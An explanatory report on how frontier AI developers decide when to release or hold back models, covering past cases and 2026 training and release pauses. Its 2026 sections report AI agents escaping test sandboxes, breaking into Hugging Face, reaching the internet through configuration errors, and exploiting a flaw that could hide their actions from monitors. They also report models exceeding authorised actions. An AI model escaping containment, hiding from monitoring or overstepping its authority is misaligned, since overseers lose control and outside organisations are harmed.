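# How risk tolerance and competition shape when frontier AI models are released

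## What is decided when a frontier model is released or held back

A frontier AI model is one at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached. These models learn from very large amounts of data, and they can write text and code, answer questions and carry out long tasks on a computer. Only a few companies can afford to train them. These frontier developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, Anthropic, which makes Claude, and Google. Each decides when to train a new model, when its own staff may use it, which outsiders get it first and when ordinary customers can have it.

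A developer that holds a model back loses revenue and perhaps its lead over rivals. If it releases the model too early, criminals may use it to break into computer systems, or the model may exceed its instructions and do damage by itself. Much of that harm falls on people who had no say in the decision. A model passes through several stages before launch, and the developer can stop at any of them.

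### From pretraining to general release

Work begins with pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data. It takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026). At this stage, the developer can postpone the start of the run. Outsiders see almost nothing of pretraining. Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) count early knowledge of a new run as sensitive business information in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, so the public will usually hear of a postponed run only if the developer announces it.

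Further training turns the result into a usable product. Staff train the model on chosen examples, and in reinforcement learning (RL) they let it attempt tasks and reward the attempts that succeed. Developers typically alternate this training with tests until the model meets their specifications. They can pause a training run, or hold back the largest run and continue with small ones. A pause can matter for safety even when no customers have access to the model, because developers now train and test models with access to tools and networks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) recounts that in July 2026, agents running a cybersecurity evaluation compromised the systems of another company, Hugging Face, which hosts models.

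Developers test a model while they are training it. They report its abilities, tests and safeguards in a document called a system card. In the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reports that it took snapshots of the model at various points and kept a "helpful only" version without safeguards. It also gave the model to outside groups, including government organisations, to test for cyber, weapons and loss-of-control risks. The developer can extend this testing for as long as it likes. Outsiders normally read about it when the card is published, after the developer has decided whether to release the model.

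The next stage is internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any outsider has access. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that internal models often run with fewer safeguards than public ones and with wider powers, such as changing experimental code or launching training runs. Companies sometimes use a model this way for a long time before releasing it, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that they may have strong reasons to keep their most advanced systems in-house permanently. A company may therefore already be using an unreleased model to speed up work on its successor.

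A developer can require a check before its staff get access to a model. Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, a test of whether the model acts as its developer intends, before it opened Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block internal use. A day is a short time for such a review, and the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's own acknowledgement that the most concerning behaviours emerged only later, in monitored internal use.

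This is also the stage when a working model is hardest for outsiders to observe. Kwon and Casper note that an internal model generates none of the user reports, independent research, press coverage or scrutiny from competitors that a released model does. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier developers, requires quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use, but the summaries are confidential and the law sets up no independent way to verify them.

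Limited access means releasing a model only to selected users, or releasing it with some capabilities blocked. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity work, and stated that its safety framework had not required this restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a wider release for Astra but limited its most advanced cyber capabilities to a group of testers, whose organisations it declined to name. Outsiders therefore usually learn that access is restricted, but not exactly who has it.

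The usual argument for limited access is that it gives defenders a head start. *The Oracle's Gambit* (2026), a game-theoretic study, compares public release with a pre-release that gives the newest model only to defenders and leaves attackers one generation behind. In its calibrated game, the pre-release was the better choice across the whole range of costs examined. The value of the head start depends on what else attackers can get. An attacker who finds a substitute elsewhere loses little time, so *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) measures the delay separately for each actor.

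General release makes the model available to ordinary customers, and the date is public. A developer that hosts the model on its own computers can still tighten the filters or withdraw it later. But once a developer publishes the model's weights (its learned parameters), anyone can download and run them, and the developer cannot recall those copies, so it has to take any precautions before publishing.

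### Five kinds of safety delay

A safety delay is a postponement, restriction or cancellation that the developer attributes to safety or security. The stages give rise to five kinds.

| Kind of delay | What stops | What can go on meanwhile |
|---|---|---|
| Training postponed | A pretraining run or a later training run | Smaller experiments; sales of existing models |
| Internal use suspended | Some or all of the staff's work with the new model | Sales of existing models; repairs to internal security |
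| Access limited | Use by most customers, or use of certain capabilities | Internal use; use by selected outsiders |
| Release postponed | General release, for a time | Internal use; more testing and training |
| Release cancelled | General release of that version, for good | Internal use; work on a successor |

One announcement can contain several of these decisions, and press accounts tend to treat them as one. When Anthropic announced a six-week delay on 30 November 2026, CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) summarised it as a delay to the model's release. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* listed three separate measures: a six-week delay to early training of the next model, which moved from November to January; a pause on general release of new advanced models; and a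 14-day wait before using newly trained models for AI research. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reported that the pause on releases would last until the company's systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard, rather than for a set period.

Delays and cancellations are also easy to confuse. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, Beaumont (2026) reported a delay in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, while the Otago Daily Times reported a cancellation in its headline, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026). A release is best called delayed only if that same version eventually ships. If a retrained successor goes out under another name instead, the earlier version's release was cancelled, even if customers barely notice the gap.

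Developers also delay models for reasons unrelated to safety. The chips may be busy serving customers, the new model may improve too little on the old one, or the marketing department may want to launch at a conference. A developer has a motive to present such delays as caution. An outsider can check whether the company named the safeguard it was waiting for during the delay, and whether it later reported that the safeguard was in place. OpenAI did both in August and September 2026. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) announced that the company had put its largest planned RL run on hold pending stronger evidence of alignment and validated safeguards. Two weeks later, OpenAI reported that it had restarted the run under new safety and security requirements. These reports make it less likely that the delay had nothing to do with safety, although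 both come from the company itself.

The reasons for holding back a model sometimes cannot be separated. OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing power used by the activity it covers, so a safety rule can cause a computing shortage. An agent that exceeds its instructions is both a safety risk and a poor product. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that GPT-6.1 Astra "didn't quite meet the bar" and that the company had to balance the model's greater persistence in completing tasks against unauthorised behaviour. A developer that cared only about customers might also have hesitated to release it.

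The length of a delay is even harder to establish, because it requires a date to count from. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) noted that the release date was unclear when OpenAI announced the slowdown. A spokesperson later told Fortune that the release had slipped by "a certain number of weeks".

### Risk tolerance, lead, race dynamics and externality

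A developer's risk tolerance is the probability and severity of harm it will accept in order to release a model. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI organisations often set their risk tolerance implicitly, through policies and practices, and that there is no established mechanism for validating, before release, a developer's decision to accept a risk. Some companies consider only marginal risk, which is the danger a new model adds to what existing models already pose. Once a rival has released a comparable model, the marginal risk of releasing one's own shrinks, so a developer can release a model that the same risk tolerance would have ruled out before.

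A developer's lead is how far it is ahead of its nearest rival. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says the gap between leading US companies is often only a few months, and the gap between US and Chinese models is generally six to 12 months (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). If the nearest rival is three months behind, a six-week delay uses up almost half the lead. Amodei was explaining why Anthropic's delay was substantial, so he had some reason to stress how narrow the gaps are.

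Race dynamics, the ways in which each developer's speed and caution respond to what it expects rivals to do, can matter more than anyone's temperament. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simulated race. Their unsafe choices followed the state of the competition rather than the level of risk or their own attitude to risk. The participants were individuals in a stylised game, not company boards, so the result is a reason to look at the state of the race but doesn't show that companies behave the same way.

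An externality is harm to others that the developer does not pay for. Developers can avoid paying partly because AI harms can be diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and partly because a company cannot pay out more than it owns. Lawyers call a company that cannot cover the harm it causes judgment-proof, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) cites strong evidence of this effect from environmental liability.

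### When another week is worth its cost

These pieces fit into one rule. The developer should wait another week while the harm avoided that it would itself bear, plus any gain in quality, exceeds the profit and position lost. In symbols, it waits while

(p₀ − p₁) × L + Q > K

Here p₀ is the chance of a serious accident if the developer releases the model now, and p₁ is the chance if it releases the model after another week's work. L is the loss the developer would bear in an accident, including damages, lost customers and a ruined reputation. Q is the value the week's work adds to the product, and K is the profit and market position the developer loses by waiting that week. The developer decides again each week whether to release or wait, and its answer tends to change because testing finds fewer faults once the easy ones have been found.

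In an invented example, a week of testing cuts the chance of a serious accident from 2% to 1.5% but does not improve the model's quality. The accident would cost society $100 billion in all, of which the developer would bear $10 billion. Waiting is therefore worth $50 million to the developer (0.5% of $10 billion) and $500 million to society (0.5% of $100 billion). If the week's delay costs the developer $200 million, it releases the model without waiting, although waiting would be better for society. The developer can make this choice without being reckless or misjudging the risk. To change the decision at that cost, either the developer's share of the loss would have to rise to $40 billion or the week of testing would have to remove the entire 2% risk.

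Users also lose something when a useful model arrives late. Even if the whole $200 million is a loss to society as well, waiting is still better for society as long as users lose less than $300 million. In *AI Safety and Competition*, Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) find that a developer without rivals releases at the best time for society when the harm to others is the same multiple of its own liability as the benefit to users is of its profit. In the example, others bear $90 billion of the harm and the developer bears $10 billion, so users would have to gain nine dollars for every dollar of profit for the developer's timing to match society's. Competition can lead to earlier release even where that condition holds. *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems* (2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, likewise finds that competing firms release before the social optimum.

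Waiting can also be worth less than the rule suggests, because releasing a model is itself a way to test it. Choi and colleagues model a developer that can either release at once or test for one period first. If the two periods count equally, testing first can be the most profitable choice only if the tests would catch more than half of unsafe systems. The result assumes that the developer can withdraw an unsafe product and prevent further damage. That is plausible for many faults in a hosted chatbot, but much less plausible for published weights or a model that has already broken into someone's network.

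Not every developer trades risk against money at a fixed rate. A company may set a ceiling on risk and refuse to release a model that exceeds it, however much money a week's delay would cost. The fixed rate then applies only to choices below the ceiling.

Outsiders don't know any of these quantities directly. They can start with how often developers in comparable positions have waited, then look at how much risk the developer has said it will accept. Next they can estimate K, the profit and competitive position the developer would lose by waiting a week. The loss of position depends on how close rivals are and whether they would also hold back. L can rise if governments, staff or the public make more of the harm fall on the developer. The hardest quantity to estimate is p₀ − p₁, the risk that another week would remove, because the developer controls most of the testing and decides what to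 publish about it. With a value or range for each quantity, an outsider can estimate the probability that a particular model will be released by a given date.

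## Past cases from 2019 to 2025

Eight cases from 2019 to 2025 are clear enough to compare, and five of them involve OpenAI. In some cases the developer held back a language model, while in others it rushed one out or its staff complained that it had.

### GPT-2 and the first staged release

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent paragraphs, and published only the smallest version, with 124 million parameters. The full model had 1.5 billion. OpenAI worried that people would use the larger versions to generate fake news, impersonate others in email or automate abusive posts, as it explained in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). It released a version with 355 million parameters in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November, nine months after the announcement.

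By August 2019, while OpenAI was still delaying the full release of GPT-2, it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model. Some developers followed OpenAI in holding back their models. Hugging Face decided not to release the large GPT-2 model, researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI withheld the large versions of their own model, and the startup AI21 Labs published only a 345-million-parameter version of its text generator. But NVIDIA trained a version of GPT-2 with 8.3 billion parameters. Little revenue depended on language models in 2019, so developers probably gave up less by holding models back than they would now.

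By November, other developers had released models larger than GPT-2. OpenAI kept to its schedule anyway because it wanted to give the field a complete test case of a staged release. It also had evidence that releasing the full model would add little danger. In a Cornell University survey, people gave the full model's text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, against 6.72 for the version already public. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of actual misuse. The lack of strong evidence does not show whether the delay prevented any harm. The smaller versions were available throughout, and OpenAI acknowledged that a motivated group could build its own copy and that it could not be aware of every threat.

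A staged release also depends on keeping the weights secure. In 2022, Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, as a hosted service before publishing the weights. The weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023).

### Before and after ChatGPT

Google had a conversational model, LaMDA, well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, but had not put it into general release. When staff asked about this at a company meeting in December, Jeff Dean, Google's head of AI, replied that the company faced much more "reputational risk" from wrong answers and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup", CNBC reported. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, also defended the slower approach, according to Gizmodo. This was a safety delay only in a loose sense. The reason they gave was mainly commercial, because wrong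 answers damage a search company's main product.

Google was not cautious for long. Within weeks it was testing chatbot products and a question-and-answer version of its search page, and in February 2023 it announced its Bard chatbot. The same month, Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI, added a chatbot to its Bing search engine. *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, quotes an interview in which Microsoft vice president Yusuf Mehdi defended early release: "You can't build the perfect product in a lab." He thought a company had to test the product with the public.

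Google's change of pace is useful evidence because the company's size and reputation were much the same in February as in December, while ChatGPT's popularity had made the risk of waiting obvious. But Pichai and Dean had already hinted in December that a launch might come, so ChatGPT may have sped up an existing plan.

Anthropic also held back a chatbot, the first version of Claude, which it trained in spring 2022 and used for safety research instead, according to its *Core views on AI safety* (2023). The company began to deploy Claude only when the gap between it and the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic linked the decision to its wish not to speed up AI progress. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, treated the delay as a costly signal, meaning an action that shows a company's intentions because the company gives something up to take it. Anthropic let a rival go first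 and so gave up the chance to define the market, which it could not get back later.

The signal did not stop the race to release models; OpenAI launched ChatGPT while Claude was still unreleased. Outsiders cannot confirm that Claude was ahead of the public models in 2022, because the claim comes from Anthropic, which made it afterward.

### From six months of testing to a few days

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and then tested and revised it, according to its *GPT-4 System Card*. It launched the model in March 2023, about seven months after training ended. OpenAI spent that long on safety work partly because it was worried about a race among AI developers. It also asked forecasters how its choices would affect the pace of AI development. They predicted that a further six-month delay or a quieter publicity campaign would reduce the acceleration, according to the *GPT-4 Technical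 Report* (2023), but OpenAI did not delay the launch further.

The months of work changed the product. In the report's side-by-side examples, an early version wrote offensive jokes that the launched version declined to write. Testers discovered some dangerous capabilities only two months into the process, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*.

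Even this long process tested one risk incompletely. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, early access to test whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. The versions the centre tested were ineffective at this, but it could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. The report concluded that a reliable judgement would need further experiments on the final model.

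A year later, OpenAI had a formal protocol for testing catastrophic risks but much less time to use it. Its leaders had set a May 2024 launch date for GPT-4o, a model that works with text, images and sound. Testers compressed the evaluations into one week, according to a Washington Post investigation republished by the Sun Journal. Three people familiar with the matter described pressure to finish in time, and one said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe.

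OpenAI disputed the conclusion more than the facts. A spokesperson, Lindsey Held, said the company "didn't cut corners" but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful. She added that OpenAI had initially held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. A member of the testing team said a week was enough to complete the tests, but he admitted that the timing had been "squeezed" and that this was not the best way to do it. The team had rehearsed and booked evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with company leaders that, if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version that the team had already tested.

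The fallback made the process safer than one might assume from the one-week figure, because OpenAI would not have had to choose between an unsafe launch and no launch if the result was bad. It did not protect against dangers that a week of testing would miss. Held said OpenAI would allow more time in future.

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had again cut the time for testing its models' safety. Staff and outside groups had recently been given just days to evaluate new models, according to eight people cited in *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary of the report. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, according to the report. OpenAI was then testing o3, which works through problems step by step before it answers. One tester called the change "reckless", and the newspaper's sources attributed the hurry to competition from Google, Meta and xAI,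 according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

The complaint also covered which models OpenAI tested. The company had promised to test whether fine-tuning could make its models more dangerous, for example in biology, but had done so only with older, weaker ones. A former employee also objected that OpenAI tested intermediate versions, called checkpoints, rather than the models it released. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing faster. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* reports that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. When the newsletter Obsolete asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to OpenAI's newly updated safety framework.

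The fall from six months to days overstates the change, because the figures measure different things. The six months before GPT-4's launch included fixes and retraining as well as testing. The week for GPT-4o covered one set of catastrophic-risk evaluations, and the days for o3 were the time certain testers had with the model. Automation can also shorten any test that a company already knows how to run, but it helps less with dangers nobody has thought to test for. GPT-4's testers needed two months to find some of those. The reports are therefore good evidence that testers had less time to explore, but weaker evidence about how much risk went undetected.

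### The open-weight model of 2025

Three months after that report, OpenAI postponed its first open-weight language model since GPT-2 for safety reasons. Days before the planned launch in mid-July 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a delay for additional safety tests and a review of "high-risk areas", and gave no new date. He explained that once weights are out, "they can't be pulled back", according to BGR's *OpenAI's Open ChatGPT Model Has Been Delayed Again*. The model, gpt-oss, came out about three weeks late, on 5 August (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*).

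OpenAI put its gpt-oss model through an unusually demanding test, described in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025). The researchers simulated an attacker with expert staff and a computing budget of at least a million dollars. They trained the model until it refused almost no harmful requests, then trained it further in biology and hacking. The altered model still scored below OpenAI's o3 on nearly all of the company's own biology tests. OpenAI's internal safety advisers concluded that it had not reached the "High" level of danger in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (OpenAI, 2025).

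Rivals' models also counted in favour of release. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with open models from three Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen3. On most of the biology tests, at least one of these already scored at or near the level of the unaltered gpt-oss. The altered version was somewhat stronger, about three to five points ahead of DeepSeek R1 on tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit. OpenAI judged the added danger small, which contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. The team had not given the Chinese models the same hostile training, so the comparison probably exaggerated what gpt-oss added. But if every developer uses this method, each new open model raises the baseline for the next, and small increases in danger can add up to a large one.

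### The cases compared

| Case | What the developer did | Reason given | Position relative to rivals | What rivals did next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Held back the full model for nine months | Misuse, such as fake news | Ahead at first; replicated within six months | Some staged their own releases; others released larger models |
| LaMDA (Google, to 2022) | Kept it from general release; exact length unclear | Wrong answers would damage Google's reputation | No popular rival chatbot until ChatGPT | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
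| Claude (Anthropic, 2022) | Kept it for research for most of a year | Avoiding faster AI progress | Ahead of public models, by its own account | OpenAI launched ChatGPT |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI, 2022–23) | Took about seven months from training to launch | Safety testing; worry about racing | Ahead of public models | Google and Microsoft announced chatbots before the launch |
| Bing Chat and Bard (Microsoft and Google, 2023) | Announced them within about ten weeks of ChatGPT | Microsoft: products need testing in public | Behind ChatGPT in popularity | OpenAI launched GPT-4 |
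| GPT-4o (OpenAI, 2024) | Fitted catastrophic-risk tests into one week | A fixed launch date; OpenAI denied cutting corners | Close rivals | No known response to the short testing |
| o3 (OpenAI, 2025) | Gave some testers only days | OpenAI: automation; sources: competition | Close rivals | No known response to the short testing |
| gpt-oss (OpenAI, 2025) | Postponed release by about three weeks | Extra safety tests; weights cannot be recalled | Comparable open models already public | No known response to the delay |

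One explanation, which fits most of the cases, is that developers wait when no rival is close. Anthropic held Claude back while it believed it was ahead, and released it after the gap had narrowed. OpenAI allowed months to test GPT-4, when no other company had a comparable model on the market, and days to test o3, when several did. Google sped up its releases after ChatGPT became popular.

The pattern does not prove that companies hurried because they feared losing customers. A close rival gives a company more to lose by waiting, but the rival's models can also reduce the risk that a new release adds, as OpenAI argued publicly for gpt-oss. Most of the hurried launches also came later, when companies had more experience and better automated tests, which could also explain the speed.

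Another explanation, that developers wait when they would be visibly responsible for any harm, doesn't fit several cases. Google gave almost exactly this reason for holding back LaMDA. But Microsoft also had a famous name to protect, and it launched Bing Chat while Google was rushing out Bard. OpenAI had a major reputation to lose by 2024, and it still compressed GPT-4o's testing into a week. Developers also waited when they were unlikely to be blamed. OpenAI delayed GPT-2 even though few victims of fake news could have traced it to the model, and Anthropic waited even though nobody would have held it liable for speeding up the race.

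Reputation therefore helps explain why Google was slower than a startup, but ChatGPT's arrival better explains when Google stopped waiting. Under the rule for waiting another week, Google's loss from an accident (L) was high throughout, and ChatGPT raised its cost of delay (K).

The last months before GPT-2's full release and the delay of gpt-oss fit the first explanation worst. In both cases, OpenAI kept waiting even though others had already released comparable or larger models. It could not recall either model's weights once they were published, whereas it could still alter or withdraw GPT-4o and o3 after launch. Two cases from one company are weak evidence, but they suggest that forecasters should expect more caution before an irreversible release, even when rivals are close behind. However, OpenAI delayed gpt-oss by only three weeks.

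### Cases missing from the record

Nearly a year after training Claude, Anthropic described its decision to hold the model back. Without that account, the case would be missing from the table, and other companies may have held back models without announcing it. The hurried cases are also incomplete, because they depend on insiders speaking to reporters. The accounts of GPT-4o and o3 came from such insiders, and both concern OpenAI. That doesn't show that Google, Meta or xAI tested for longer, since their staff may have talked less.

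The stated reasons are also hard to check. OpenAI first postponed its open-weight model in June 2025, when Altman said the researchers had done "something unexpected and quite amazing", according to Tech.co's *OpenAI Delays Open-Weight AI Model for ‘Something Amazing’*. A month later, OpenAI cited safety for another delay. Both reasons may be true, and the later research paper supports the safety explanation, but OpenAI could have continued product work during the second delay without outsiders knowing.

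Eight cases are too few to separate the effects of competition, reputation and irreversibility, especially since one company accounts for more than half of them. The cases are also unusual. Developers released many other models in these years without announcing any delay, so the share of these eight cases in which the developer waited does not indicate how often developers wait in general.

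## The delays and pauses of 2026

From 2019 to 2025, the known safety delays all affected a model's release. In 2026, developers also stopped training and limited their own staff's use of new models. Anthropic and OpenAI made nearly all of these decisions. Most came after a summer in which AI agents escaped from tests and, in some cases, broke into other organisations' computers.

### Anthropic holds back Mythos

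Anthropic's staff had wide access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, but ordinary customers could not use any version of Mythos until June. In October, Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had held the model back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a blog post hostile to the company, quotes the remark.

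Anthropic delayed the public release of Mythos over concern that criminals would use it to break into computer systems. Meanwhile, selected partners used it, and Anthropic kept selling its other models, including Opus 4.7, which customers were using by May. According to Tech Trenches, an unauthorised group got access to Mythos in April, on the day Anthropic announced it.

In June, Anthropic released Fable, a version of Mythos 5 with safeguards that block some of its abilities to prevent misuse. Anthropic had decided that the version without safeguards was too great a cyber risk for public release, as the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* explains. The US government soon restricted even the version with safeguards.

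The delay lasted between three and four months counting from the start of wide internal use, or about two months counting from the April announcement. Anthropic would have needed several weeks of testing before any launch, so some of the time before April was not extra delay. Outsiders could see that access was restricted from April to June, but they have only the company's account of the earlier weeks and of the size of the lead it gave up.

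Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, partly agrees with Amodei's wider claim that Anthropic has repeatedly sacrificed revenue and its lead for its mission. He thinks the company sometimes makes sacrifices to do the right thing and sometimes doesn't, and that at other times circumstances force its decisions in ways that aren't obvious. A chip shortage, for example, could keep a large model from the public just as caution would.

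OpenAI restricted a model at an earlier stage. It suspended its own staff's use of a long-horizon model, one built to work on a task for long stretches without help. Anthropic's staff, by contrast, could use Mythos for most of the delay.

### After the break-in at Hugging Face

After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI stopped some of its training. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in the reinforcement learning (RL) that prepares its latest models for release. It kept its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August. Customers could still use its existing models.

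OpenAI also introduced monitoring tools that alert safety and security staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model. If staff can't resolve the alert in that time, the tools automatically trigger a pause, Fortune (2026) reported. Some pauses can now begin without an executive's decision, and the public may never hear about the short ones.

Anthropic also had incidents, in which Claude models took unauthorised actions during tests for which the company had deliberately switched off their usual cyber safeguards. In one case, a third party's test environment was misconfigured. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published on 31 August, Anthropic disclosed that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, paused its higher-risk RL environments (simulated settings in which a model practises tasks).

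The company also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy teams, and product teams stopped developing new features, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). Each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old work. The transfers had started in April, Fortune reported, so the July break-in cannot have prompted all of them. Anthropic also cut off most outbound internet traffic from its computing clusters by default and built a system that ends a test if the model appears to be trying to escape.

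These transfers delay work less visibly than a training pause does. Anthropic could keep every launch date and still lose months of work on new features. Outsiders can't measure that loss because they have no record of what the engineers would otherwise have built.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, mentioned in September that the company had delayed a model in its Muse series over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). He was suggesting at the time that the industry did not need a general slowdown. Showing that Meta was already cautious strengthened his case, so he had some reason to attribute the delay to these concerns.

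### OpenAI's September pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. This time it suspended both training and internal use of its most capable models. The pause ended on 1 October after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

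During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of its restricted research environments. The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws and services that OpenAI had misconfigured to escape, move between systems and reach the live internet. One flaw, in a data compression tool called Brotli that many web programs use, could have let an attacker run code on other people's machines. OpenAI repaired the weaknesses and tightened its network restrictions before it restarted training.

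At the end, OpenAI said only that it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which leaves open the possibility of a harder route. On 22 October two outside safety groups, METR and Redwood Research, reported several further vulnerabilities from a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the groups that it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the groups had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

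OpenAI did not disclose the restart until 23 October, 22 days after the pause ended. That delay was twice as long as the pause itself. A forecaster relying on public statements in mid-October would have assumed that OpenAI's training was still paused, and would have predicted too late a release date for its next model.

On 28 September, during the training pause, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In the tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do. This decision was separate from the pause, which ended three days later. OpenAI lost less by shelving this model than it would have by holding back a flagship, because it still had GPT-6 Astra to sell.

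### Anthropic's announcement of 30 November

The largest measure that Anthropic announced on 30 November was delaying pretraining from November to January. The delay would last at least six weeks, and the company would extend it if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that no incident had prompted the decision, which Amodei described as a way "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

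Anthropic did not make the delay depend on what rivals did, but it did not intend to stop altogether. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) still considers a halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". According to the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the delay was "primarily" to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, so it may also have had lesser reasons.

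The company used the time to strengthen its defences. It had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others. It had also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models to make their weights harder to steal. Mathur adds that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, a number Amodei considered typical of what AI-driven searches were finding across the industry. The count does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

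#### How much the pretraining delay slows progress

Six weeks is a long time for competing AI developers when measured by progress. METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. By that estimate, six weeks of progress in late 2026 equals about 12 weeks of progress in late 2025.

But Anthropic continued its smaller-scale research. Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that this would recover some, but by no means all, of the lost time, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Researchers can keep improving their methods while they wait, then use the better methods in the run that starts in January.

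The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated a much smaller effect. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that in the group's model the delay pushes back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly understates the effect. This does not contradict Amodei's figure, which describes when a particular training run starts. A company can lose most of six weeks on its next model even if dangerous capabilities arrive almost as soon as they would have without the delay.

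#### The hold on general release

The pause on general release delayed some launches. Anthropic had found that its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect harmful requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models.

It is unclear when the hold began or which models it covers. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Either the hold started in the three weeks after that, or Anthropic did not count these updates as new frontier models. If it did not count them, customers may keep getting new versions during the hold.

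Anthropic had also delayed full internal deployment of a frontier model and limited its use while the company continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. Amodei named neither the model nor the dates in the passage that CyberScoop quotes, so this delay could be one of those already described.

#### The 14-day wait

The 14-day wait applies to each newly trained model that advances the frontier, and it restricts only the model's use in research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security work can begin as soon as the company approves the model for internal use. The wait is meant to give people time to study each model before it helps build the next one. Amodei called it an experiment and wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

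Customers might not notice this delay, but it may slow progress more than the postponed pretraining run. Lifland estimates that if Anthropic kept to the 14-day wait throughout the period when AI was rapidly speeding up its own development, AI research would be fully automated about two weeks later, and nearly all white-collar work about four weeks later. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, find that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) by 37 days.

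Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's model, so neither independently confirms the other. A two-week wait doesn't simply add two weeks, because it recurs with each new model and its effects accumulate. The loss is limited, though, because researchers can keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. The estimates also assume that Anthropic will keep to the rule for years, or at least until the milestones are reached, but so far it has promised only a trial.

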